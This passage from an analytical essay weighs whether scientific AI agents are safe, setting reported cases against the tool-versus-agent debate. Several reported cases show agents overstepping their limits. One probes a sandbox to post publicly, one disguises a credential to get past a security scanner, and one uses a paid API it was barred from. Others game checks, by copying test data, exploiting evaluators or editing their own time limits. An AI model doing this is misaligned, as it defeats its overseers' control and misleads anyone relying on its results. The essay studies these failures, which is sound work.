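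Mowshowitz's reading would have much stronger support if the system had raised the limit before any experiment came close to it, collected computing power for later use or hidden its edits. In the screenshot, it wrote down what had gone wrong and the change it would make. This openness is only weak evidence against deliberate deception, since a model that saw nothing wrong with the edit would have had no reason to hide it.

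Behaviour can also look strategic without any understanding behind it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which biologists studied small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. The biologists tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway. The programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it, although they had no language in which to plan a deception.

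Mowshowitz calls the episode a harmless toy example and welcomes it as an early sign of problems that could later become real. His advice that nobody should let an AI system write and run code without at least a sandbox is sound whichever explanation of the edit is correct.

### Whether the motive matters

The commenter who compared the AI Scientist to a junior engineer added that, in a sense, its reasons did not matter, because it had removed a barrier that people had put there, whether it fully understood the situation or just saw an obstacle to passing a test.

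This is right about the immediate effect. If the only limit is in experiment.py, the three-hour job uses its third hour whichever of the three reasons led to the edit, and the developers pay the same bill. The edit was also misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the developers intended the system to make the experiment faster. A model can be misaligned in this sense just by misreading its prompt.

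The reasons for the edit matter more for predicting what other agents will do. If the model misunderstood the task, better models and clearer prompts should make such edits less common. If it was indifferent to unstated limits, a more capable model may be better at removing them, and developers will have to state or enforce every limit they care about. If a system does seek resources as a means to its goals, stating a limit may not be enough, because the system would have a reason to look for a way around it.

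In their 2026 statement, the developers describe the attempts as easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability, and wonder what a more devious agent might try. Comparing older and newer models in the same harness would help to answer this. Lu and colleagues compared models this way for paper quality and found that newer models wrote better papers. The main text of their 2026 article does not mention the edits to the time limit, so it does not show whether newer models made them more or less often.

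## Later cases of research agents exceeding their instructions

Between February 2025 and August 2026, developers and independent testers described research agents other than The AI Scientist that exploited the program scoring their work or did something their instructions prohibited. At least one of these agents had noted the rule in its own log before breaking it. Nobody has shown that The AI Scientist did this before it edited its time limit in 2024.

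Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for cases where a model in reinforcement learning learns an unintended solution because it earns a high reward. Many people now use it for any specification gaming by a language model, even outside training.

The best-known incident of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* mentions, rather than in scientific work.

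### The AI CUDA Engineer

Most AI systems run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Fast kernels save computing time and energy, but few programmers can write them. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's framework for programming its GPUs.

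The AI CUDA Engineer starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Language models rewrite the operation as a kernel, and an evaluation program checks the output against PyTorch's and measures the speed. The models then try to make the kernel faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, and 381 times for one operation.

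Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and found that they were exploiting the evaluation program. A memory-handling fault in that program had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. By 24 February Sakana AI had admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

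The company's researchers later described a second problem, this time with KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found faults in about 40 of those tasks. In some, for example, the correct output is very small. If it is 0.000001 and the checker tolerates an error of 0.00001, a kernel can return zero without calculating anything and still pass.

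In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the faulty tasks. Some kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster only because they exploited a loophole, and a few such kernels can distort an average. If 98 kernels run 1.5 times faster and two fake ones seem to run 80 times faster, the average is (98 × 1.5 + 2 × 80)/100 = 3.07, although the median is still 1.5.

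All this could happen without any model intending to cheat. The revised system gives its language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that passes without doing the work will probably be among the fastest, so the models receive it as one of the best examples to imitate. FunSearch's tampering with a stored answer arose in a similar loop.

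The false results also spread beyond the test, because Sakana AI had released about 30,000 kernels for other researchers to use, including as training data. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a newer system with this archive on 59 problems. For each problem, it had to check the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and move on to the next fastest if that one failed.

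### Agents with written rules

The accounts of the AI CUDA Engineer mention no instruction against exploiting the evaluation program, but *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents explicit rules. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark, such as one in school mathematics or programming. It was forbidden to train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model.

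Some agents broke these rules. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test questions into the training data for its model, and a comment in one of its scripts labelled them as exact samples from the benchmark. In another case it renamed the functions in the questions but kept the rest identical, which Rank and colleagues regard as an attempt to obscure the copying. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted a ready-made one, explaining the substitution in its script. Rank and colleagues used a separate language model to check the agents' code and data for such violations, and they gave flagged runs the score of the untrained model.

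Another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had a key to OpenAI's API, which gives paid access to the company's models. It needed the key to score its work, and its instructions prohibited any other use. About two and a half hours into the run, the agent noted that it could not use the API to generate training data, and switched to public datasets. But the model it was training kept producing garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent ran a script that used the API to write training examples.

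Rank and colleagues found both moments in the agent's log. They think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still read, which is also how Kirgis and colleagues explain instruction drift. The log therefore shows that the agent had access to the rule earlier, but not that it still did when it broke the rule.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two incidents with a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

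The first incident happened while the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and posted the result publicly.

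The two instructions conflicted, so the model may have misjudged which one applied. The block was another sign that OpenAI did not want the upload, but the model may have treated it as a technical fault, as the AI Scientist may have treated its time-outs. OpenAI does not quote the model's reasoning from this run. It reports that earlier models also tried to post to GitHub but gave up when the sandbox stopped them.

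OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, the first with 3,030 steps and the last with 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The idea was useful to the contest, but OpenAI didn't get to decide whether to publish it.

In the second incident, the model was trying to solve a problem for which other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover them from the evaluation system. When a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation than in the GitHub case.

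OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When the company recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and had seen no further serious cases when it published the post several weeks later.

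### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR measures this with more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

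METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task prohibits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

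| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 3/10 = 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 7/10 = 70 percent if it counts as success, and 3/6 = 50 percent if the four cheating attempts are excluded. The model's horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer, or about the same length, depending on the method.

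The first method, METR's standard one, in effect assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, while counting the attempts as successes assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR reports no effect outside the tests, but the missing measurement mattered because METR also had to judge whether the model could automate AI research. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate it. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. If later models cheated much less, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

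### Rules, knowledge and outside effects

The cases differ in how clearly people had stated the limit, what the agent's own record reveals and whether anything outside the test changed:

| Case | Was there a stated rule? | Does the agent's record show that it knew the rule? | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, time limit | Not in the released prompts | No | None reported |
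| AI CUDA Engineer | None reported | None reported | False speed-ups in published work and data |
| Claude Opus 4.6, test questions | Yes | Its script labels the copied questions | None reported |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, API | Yes | Yes, hours before the violation | Unauthorised use of a paid service |
| OpenAI's model, GitHub | Yes, but another instruction conflicted with it | Not reported | A public post that other contestants used |
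| OpenAI's model, scanner | A security control blocked it | Yes, it said it was bypassing the control | An attempt to get other systems' private solutions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In some tasks | Not reported for individual tasks | None reported |

The scanner case is the most serious of these, although the agent did the least visible damage. In 2024, developers could still hope that stating the limit clearly would have prevented the edit. In the scanner case, the model met a working barrier, recognised its purpose and looked for a way past it. The AI CUDA Engineer had a larger effect on other researchers' work, but its record contains much less evidence that any model knew it was breaking a rule.

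### How often it happens

These cases do not show how common the behaviour is. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their anecdotes that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but nobody counted the uneventful runs on the same projects. OpenAI reports two incidents with its long-horizon model but not the number of sessions, so the rate cannot be calculated.

Developers also decide what to publish about their own systems. Sakana AI admitted the fault in its evaluation after outsiders failed to confirm its results. METR is independent of OpenAI, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The post gives no figure for the rate of cheating.

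METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. All 39 were in three of the tasks, including one where o3 did it in all 21 runs. There were no cases in the 55 runs on the other tasks. The behaviour was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on METR's general software tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The rate on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

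In PostTrainBench, the judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test data 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, since Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was never flagged, came second with 21.6 percent against 23.2, so the evidence is weak. The judge could also make mistakes, and some violations may have been accidental. One benchmark's test questions were in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice what the file contained.

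### A test with planted shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, set out to measure the rate directly. They gave seven agents small data-analysis tasks with a deliberate flaw. Using the flaw improves the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the agent has to predict a number y from 50 measurements, x:

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise.

The first term is the pattern that a sound analysis would find. The second, b_e, is a fixed shift in all the data from one source e, such as a device that always reads 3 units too high. The public test uses the same devices as the training data, so an agent can get a very good score by estimating each device's shift from its past readings. The hidden test uses new devices, for which the agent has no past readings.

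Two language models judged 1,258 runs and on average classified 57.1 percent as reward hacking. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule that warned against this kind of shortcut. The rate was 54.0 percent with the rule and 60.2 percent without it. With the rule, the rate fell most for GPT-5.4, from 62 to 38 percent, but rose for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51 to 59 percent.

These figures do not mean that agents knowingly cheated in over half the runs, because without the extra rule, the instructions asked only for the lowest error on the public test. The sample log in those instructions included an attempt to predict from group averages, which is essentially the shortcut in the device task. A person in a prediction contest might well do the same. The 54 percent figure is better evidence of rule-breaking, although the judges could also count a submission that reached the shortcut through ordinary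 optimisation.

In one task the labels were random, so no legitimate method could predict them. Agents often used the test answers to compare their methods, despite an explicit ban, but the judges counted this as a violation only if the submitted program benefited from it.

Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents recognised what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88 percent of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. This includes runs in which the agent described the shortcut as a good method. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it that way in 78 percent of these runs and questioned the method's validity in only 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method's validity in 35 percent of these runs but still submitted the result.

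The same researchers had earlier tried to provoke cheating in autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents improve the training of a language model. They ran five agents, then tried telling agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results, or setting them unreachable targets. They saw no clear cheating. Researchers seldom publish uneventful runs like these, and this account appears only in an appendix.

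BaitBench estimates how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. The rate in ordinary research also depends on how many tasks have a shortcut. If agents take available shortcuts 54 percent of the time, they would do so in 5.4 percent of all tasks when one task in ten has a shortcut, and in 27 percent when half do. None of these studies measures how common shortcuts are in a working laboratory, and all of them involve software or machine learning, so they give no rate for biology or chemistry.

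## The argument that scientific AI is safe

A scientific program can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. It is safe in one sense if it takes no harmful action of its own. BLAST, for example, cannot delete a researcher's data or send messages. It is safe in a second sense if it gives no serious help to people who would misuse it, such as someone planning a poisoning. It is safe in a third sense if it does not mislead its users with false results. An agent that only writes reports can still be dangerous in this third sense. If it names the wrong gene as the reason a bacterial strain survives a disinfectant, a hospital could change its cleaning routine and fail to kill the bacteria.

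A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. An agent that always does what its user intends would greatly help a user who wants to poison someone. A program that prints random gene names would be useless to that user and does no direct damage, but it misleads anyone who believes its output.

### Four premises

The usual argument for the safety of scientific AI is mainly about harmful actions. It has four premises:

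1. A scientific purpose confines what the system does.
2. The system's output is information, and nothing happens until a person acts on it.
3. Humans set the goal and can check the answer.
4. If the system fails, the failure stays inside the analysis.

Therefore, people can use the system safely while the alignment problem remains unsolved.

Part of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to know what goes on inside the model. Even a badly misaligned system can do little damage if it can only print text for a careful reader. But whether the premises hold depends on how people set up the system, and "scientific AI" covers systems as different as BLAST and the AI Scientist.

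| Premise | BLAST | Co-scientist | Automated scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose confines it | True, because its code does nothing else | Partly true, because its harness offers few actions | False |
| Output is information | True | True while people run the experiments | False, because its code runs before anyone reads it |
| Humans set the goal and can check | True | True, but a check may take months in a laboratory | Partly true, because people set only a broad topic and checking takes an expert |
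| Failures stay inside | True until someone acts on the result | True until someone acts on the result | True only if the sandbox works |

Google's Co-Scientist fits the co-scientist column when it proposes hypotheses. It worked as an automated scientist when it ran computer science experiments by itself in 2026.

### Whether a scientific purpose confines a system

BLAST can only compare sequences because its programmers wrote no code for anything else. Their purpose explains why they wrote it that way, but the code sets the limit. A general language model given the same purpose in its prompt has only an instruction to follow, and can still do whatever its harness permits. The AI Scientist, for example, was being used for a purely scientific purpose when one of its experiments kept relaunching itself.

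Scientific work often requires a wider action space than other work. An agent can write poems without any permissions, but one that compares two bacterial strains may need a network connection to download a genome and permission to install software. Machine learning experiments consist of running new code.

Defenders of the premise can point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, so a stated purpose does influence them. This probably explains why most runs stay on their task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, kept to their research questions for days, although they drifted from some of their instructions. Training makes a model likely to keep to its purpose, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that BLAST's code does.

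### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

The idea that an AI system is safe if it only gives advice is older than language model agents. Its best-known defence is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and wrote the piece to explain why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI.

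The institute expected that an AI far more intelligent than people would pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it, so it wanted to work out beforehand how to give the AI a goal that was good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute believed it had succeeded and 100 brilliant people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He thought it safer to build the AI as a tool.

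His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that share their first step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given the data D | The same |
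| Step 2 | Explain A to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out A |

Suppose a chemist wants the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield, and the data point to 640 °C. A narrow tool displays 640 and adds that 610 would be almost as good, while an agent sets the furnace to 640. Suppose also that the furnace lining cracks above 620, which the chemist knows but the data don't show. The chemist can choose 610 after reading the tool's answer, but the agent will have cracked the lining before the chemist can step in.

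Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and so could choose the tool version. He also saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive anyone, since it has no instruction to use its explanation to maximise anything.

Language model agents fit this scheme well. The model only writes a tool call, and the harness carries it out, so a developer can make the harness display each call and wait for a person to approve it. This is difficult when an agent takes many steps. The AI Scientist edits and reruns its code many times for a single idea, and someone who read and approved every edit would be doing much of the work the developers built the system to take over.

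Some of Karnofsky's critics objected that a tool may have to collect data, which is itself an action. He answered that the tool could work from fixed data and take only a short list of safe actions, such as querying a search service. If it needed more data, it could explain what it needed and why. Once experience had shown that this step worked in a particular field, people could let the tool proceed there without review. Co-Scientist's searches of protein and drug databases are the kind of safe action he described.

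### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the explaining step hides most of the problem. "Explain A to the user" is easy to say in English, but a program needs a measure of what makes one explanation better than another. If the measure is how well the user's beliefs match reality afterwards, the program can score well with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A patient who is told that death is certain may give up treatment and die, making the forecast accurate. If the measure is the user's happiness, the program can score well by saying whatever pleases the user.

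This objection applies to language models because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people can give a high rating to an answer that is convincing but false. This can happen without any plot against the user. The objection doesn't apply to BLAST, which fills in a fixed report rather than choosing words for their effect.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge the advice, and human approval adds little protection if the person has to take the plan on faith. If a chess program tells a player to move a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a program offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm from reading the sequence that the protein will fold into the right shape.

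The best reply is that scientists can test an answer without following the reasoning behind it. The CASP organisers tested AlphaFold's predictions this way, and experts tested the leukaemia drugs Co-Scientist proposed on cells. This works if the test is harmless and fairly cheap, but much less well if the test itself is dangerous, as trying a new pattern of voltages in a tokamak could be.

Yudkowsky gave another reason to think that Karnofsky had misjudged software. People notice the programs that show them suggestions, but most code acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's permission, and a factory robot moves on its own rather than displaying a proposed movement for a worker to copy. Human approval takes time, and engineers usually decide that it isn't worth the delay. The tokamak controller could not have worked with human approval because it acted far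 too fast.

In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't represent roads as he would, yet its display makes sense to him. He asked for examples of existing software for which building a tool and testing it had failed. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to support a general lesson. He offered the winning entry in a Netflix contest to predict film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms whose predictions would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good displays for understanding it. The language models of 2026 are closer to Yudkowsky's example, because the explanations they can always produce may not be the reason their answers are right, as Eulig's particle experiments showed.

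Karnofsky once assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and he thought the difference between tools and agents was a likely one. By the time he wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he had dropped that assumption as he got to know the field. He did not retract the distinction itself, but he no longer believed that it explained the experts' lack of concern.

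### Whether people go on checking

A tool's safety depends on people actually checking its answers, not just being able to. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system less as it improves, because they come to trust it and lose the skill they would need to correct it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation without looking at the road signs.

Suppose an agent delivers 200 results a month, of which 10 percent are wrong. A biologist reads all of them and catches 90 percent of the errors, so 2 of the 20 wrong results get through. The laboratory then switches to a better model that is wrong only 4 percent of the time. The biologist relaxes and reads a quarter of the results, as carefully as before. She now catches an average of 8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.8 of the 8 wrong results, so about 6 get through, three times as many as with the less reliable model.

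People can also make a good system worse. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, strong players at first did better than the programs alone by choosing among their suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A biologist who overrules a sound result because it looks odd would similarly make a good system worse.

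A result is easiest to check when it contains everything needed to prove it correct, as FunSearch's sets of points do, and a more capable program doesn't make that check harder. But many results can't be checked this way. Beel and colleagues had to read the AI Scientist's code as well as its paper to find the faulty experiment.

### Why developers turn tools into agents

Branwen's main argument is that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer, because people usually want a result rather than a recommendation. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination and needs directions only because the car doesn't yet drive itself.

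Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. Consider a hypothetical laboratory in which planning, running and analysing one round of an experiment takes nine days, and a scientist takes another day to approve the next round. Removing the approval would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If an agent cuts the nine days to half a day, a round takes a day and a half, two-thirds of which is waiting for approval. Removing the approval would now make the laboratory three times as fast, so keeping the scientist in the loop sacrifices much more speed than before, even though her job hasn't changed.

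Branwen also argues that a system learns better when it is free to act. A program that can choose its next experiment needs less data than one that receives a fixed set. For example, if a chemist wants to find the best of ten catalysts, testing each ten times takes 100 tests. A program that drops the seven weakest after three tests each, and tests the other three ten times each, needs 21 + 30 = 51. Branwen adds that an agent that learns when not to act can match any tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice.

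The comparison is about what the best agent could achieve with enough data. It doesn't cover how useful the extra ability would be in a given laboratory, or what the agent might damage while learning. Prediction alone has also advanced science considerably. AlphaFold learned from structures that people had already collected, and language models get most of their general knowledge from existing text. Branwen accepts that prediction can produce capable systems, but warns that a model trained only to predict text can learn to imitate an agent, as the 2020 language model GPT-3 did.

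Events have favoured Branwen's economic argument, as developers have connected language models to command lines, instruments and furnaces. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also claims that training models to be effective tends to make them more agentic, whether or not developers want this. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test. This single case is weak evidence for the claim, because the developers had given the model a task and the means to act.

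This pressure changes what a laboratory puts in charge of its existing narrow tools, without turning the tools themselves into agents. BLAST has gained features since 1990, but it still only compares sequences.

A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way advice can lead to agency. A planning tool searches for the best plan its user can carry out with the available resources, such as money, energy and equipment. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. If a chemist asks how to screen 10,000 compounds by Friday, the best plan may be to let the AI operate the robots. The post calls this a fairly weak argument. The chemist can also refuse, or exclude the AI from the resources a plan may use, but under a deadline she may find the advice sensible and take it.

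### Services with limited tasks

Even if agents are inevitable, their developers can limit what each one does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a limited task and together can do anything a general intelligence could. One service would be developing new services. Some services would be agents, but with goals limited in time, scope and resources. An agent given an hour to design a primer, the short piece of DNA that starts a copying reaction, gains nothing from collecting computing power for next year.

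Drexler also had a plan for dealing with untrustworthy advice. Several systems would compete to propose solutions, while others competed to find faults in them. The systems would need different knowledge and abilities, and the critics would have no memory of earlier rounds, since they might otherwise learn to cooperate with the systems they judged.

Google's Co-Scientist resembles such an arrangement in having separate agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. But it lacks the diversity that Drexler thought necessary, because all the agents use Gemini and can share its errors.

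Drexler had expected specialised systems, but in 2023 he acknowledged that a single general language model could supply many services, such as translation, medical answers and code. He took this as support for his view that a general ability can fill a limited role. He also wrote that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that their development was likely. He expected AI services to bring many risks, including help for people with bad intentions, and never presented his proposal as a guarantee of safety.

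The role also has to limit what the model can actually do. A developer can call a language model a "plotting service" and still run the code it writes with permission to change every file in the laboratory.

### Tegmark's and Aguirre's tools

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues that the United States and China should stop racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He says they should instead develop "tool AI" as fast as possible, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples are AlphaFold, autonomous driving and today's military AI.

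In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre likewise argues for tools in science. Physicists already exist, so he sees no need for an AI to be one, and he thinks better tools would let millions of human researchers do more. He admits that this would delay some cures, which he considers a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can still build more powerful systems later if somebody finds a safe way, but may not be able to undo a disaster.

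One objection is that these tools include agents. A self-driving car perceives the road, chooses each action and carries it out without approval, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated one as more autonomous than Claude with tools. Tegmark's definition of tool AI also includes control, so people can control tool AI by definition, but that doesn't show whether a particular research agent is tool AI.

Tegmark can answer that he is setting a condition for approval. A company would have to show that it can control a system before selling it, as a drug company has to show that a drug is safe. Aguirre makes a similar point by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw isn't safe just because it's a tool, but people can manage its dangers. Read this way, the proposal is consistent and demanding, and it doesn't support the claim that a system is safe merely because it does science.

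Aguirre says a demonstration would require that people make the important decisions and that developers guarantee the limits on any actions a system takes by itself. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number. The reason could be a mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will make it possible to prove that a person can always shut down a much larger program.

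Without a proof, the evidence has to come from testing. If the chance of failure is p per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. So 300 hours without a failure are enough to be fairly confident that failures happen in less than 1 percent of hours. Tegmark cites a limit of 0.0001 percent per hour for jet engine failures. Testing an agent to that limit would take about 3 million hours without a failure. A long run of the AI Scientist lasts roughly 15 hours, so this would take 200,000 such runs, all with the same model and harness.

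A laboratory doesn't need to protect a folder of plots to the standards of a jet engine. A failure rate of 1 percent may be acceptable if a failure wastes an afternoon and there is a backup. The calculation mainly shows that a few dozen successful runs can prove little about rare and serious failures.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without trying to change it. Its name is easily confused with that of the AI Scientist, a different system that carries out studies.

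The design has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the evidence fits several theories, the system is supposed to remain uncertain among them. Neither part has a goal in the world, and the developers would train the system to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them. This is meant to remove the incentive to choose answers for their effect on the listener, which worried Yudkowsky.

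If a researcher asked Scientist AI why a strain of bacteria survives a disinfectant, it might assign a probability of 0.6 to a new gene, 0.3 to a change in an existing one and 0.1 to an error in the data. It could also suggest which experiment would best distinguish between these explanations, but it would not order the chemicals or run the experiment.

Scientist AI is as general as a chat model in its range of tasks, but its action space is closer to that of BLAST. It would therefore satisfy the premise about information far better than an automated scientist does. Bengio also hopes to use it as a guard for agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the harness would block the action if the estimate was too high.

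The proposal depends on people leaving the system as it is. Anyone could ask which action would most probably achieve a result, connect the answer to a robot and repeat the question after every step. This would restore the second step and recreate Karnofsky's agent. The guard also has to estimate harm correctly in unfamiliar situations, where this is hardest to do. An honest account of how a toxin works would still help someone who wanted to poison people.

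### Whether failures stay inside the analysis

A wrong E-value in a BLAST report has no effect outside the report until a biologist acts on it, and the consequences then depend on what she does. The effects can be wide when many people act on the same information. For example, when thousands of drivers follow directions from Google Maps, they change the traffic it was predicting, and Branwen notes that this can make an area worse to drive in. The AI CUDA Engineer's faulty kernels similarly reached other researchers through a published archive.

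An automated scientist's failures can have effects outside the analysis before anyone reads the result, as happened with the AI Scientist's runaway processes and the public post by OpenAI's long-horizon model. A defender of the premise would say that these are failures of the sandbox and that a properly isolated agent is as harmless as BLAST.

This leads to a more modest and more persuasive view, that research agents pose ordinary engineering risks. The AI Scientist filled a disk because nobody had set a quota, and FunSearch changed a stored answer because its programs could reach it. Engineers know the remedies: a quota, a timer in a separate process, answers on another machine, backups, and no more permissions than a program needs. These measures work whether or not the model understood its prompt, so on this view, calling the faults misalignment adds little to explaining them.

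Laboratories have always relied on imperfect parts. Students misread instructions, purchased software contains bugs, and instruments drift. Supervisors take on new students without first proving that they have the right values. They start students on tasks where they can do little harm, check their work, and give them more freedom as their record grows. Karnofsky suggested much the same approach for tools. Dangerous automation is not new either. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a firm whose trading software ran up heavy losses, and explains that such systems act too fast for people to find a fault in time. People can learn from that case without a theory of machine goals. Most failures of research agents have done far less harm, and developers found them in the logs and fixed them, which is how engineering normally makes things safer.

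Much of this argument is right. For an agent that analyses copies of public data in a sandbox without a network connection, ordinary precautions probably reduce the risk to that of other software. The argument is less convincing for capable agents with wide permissions, because the usual risk calculations assume that a fault doesn't search for a way past the safeguards. If a barrier fails to stop 1 percent of bad actions, a single attempt will probably fail, but an agent that makes 200 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, chance of getting through. OpenAI's long-horizon model kept looking for a weakness in its sandbox until it found one.

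Security engineers can reply that they have dealt with determined opponents for decades. A bank assumes that some of its employees may steal, and limits what any of them can do alone. A laboratory could treat its agent the same way, as an insider it doesn't trust. This is a good answer that keeps the problem within engineering, but it is expensive, and most laboratories don't work like banks. A student also earns more freedom through their own record, while a laboratory may replace its language model several times a year and let each new model keep the old one's permissions.

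The engineering view supports the conclusion that a research agent is safe enough if it operates behind barriers suited to what it can do. The four premises were instead meant to show that such barriers are unnecessary when the work is scientific.

### Misuse

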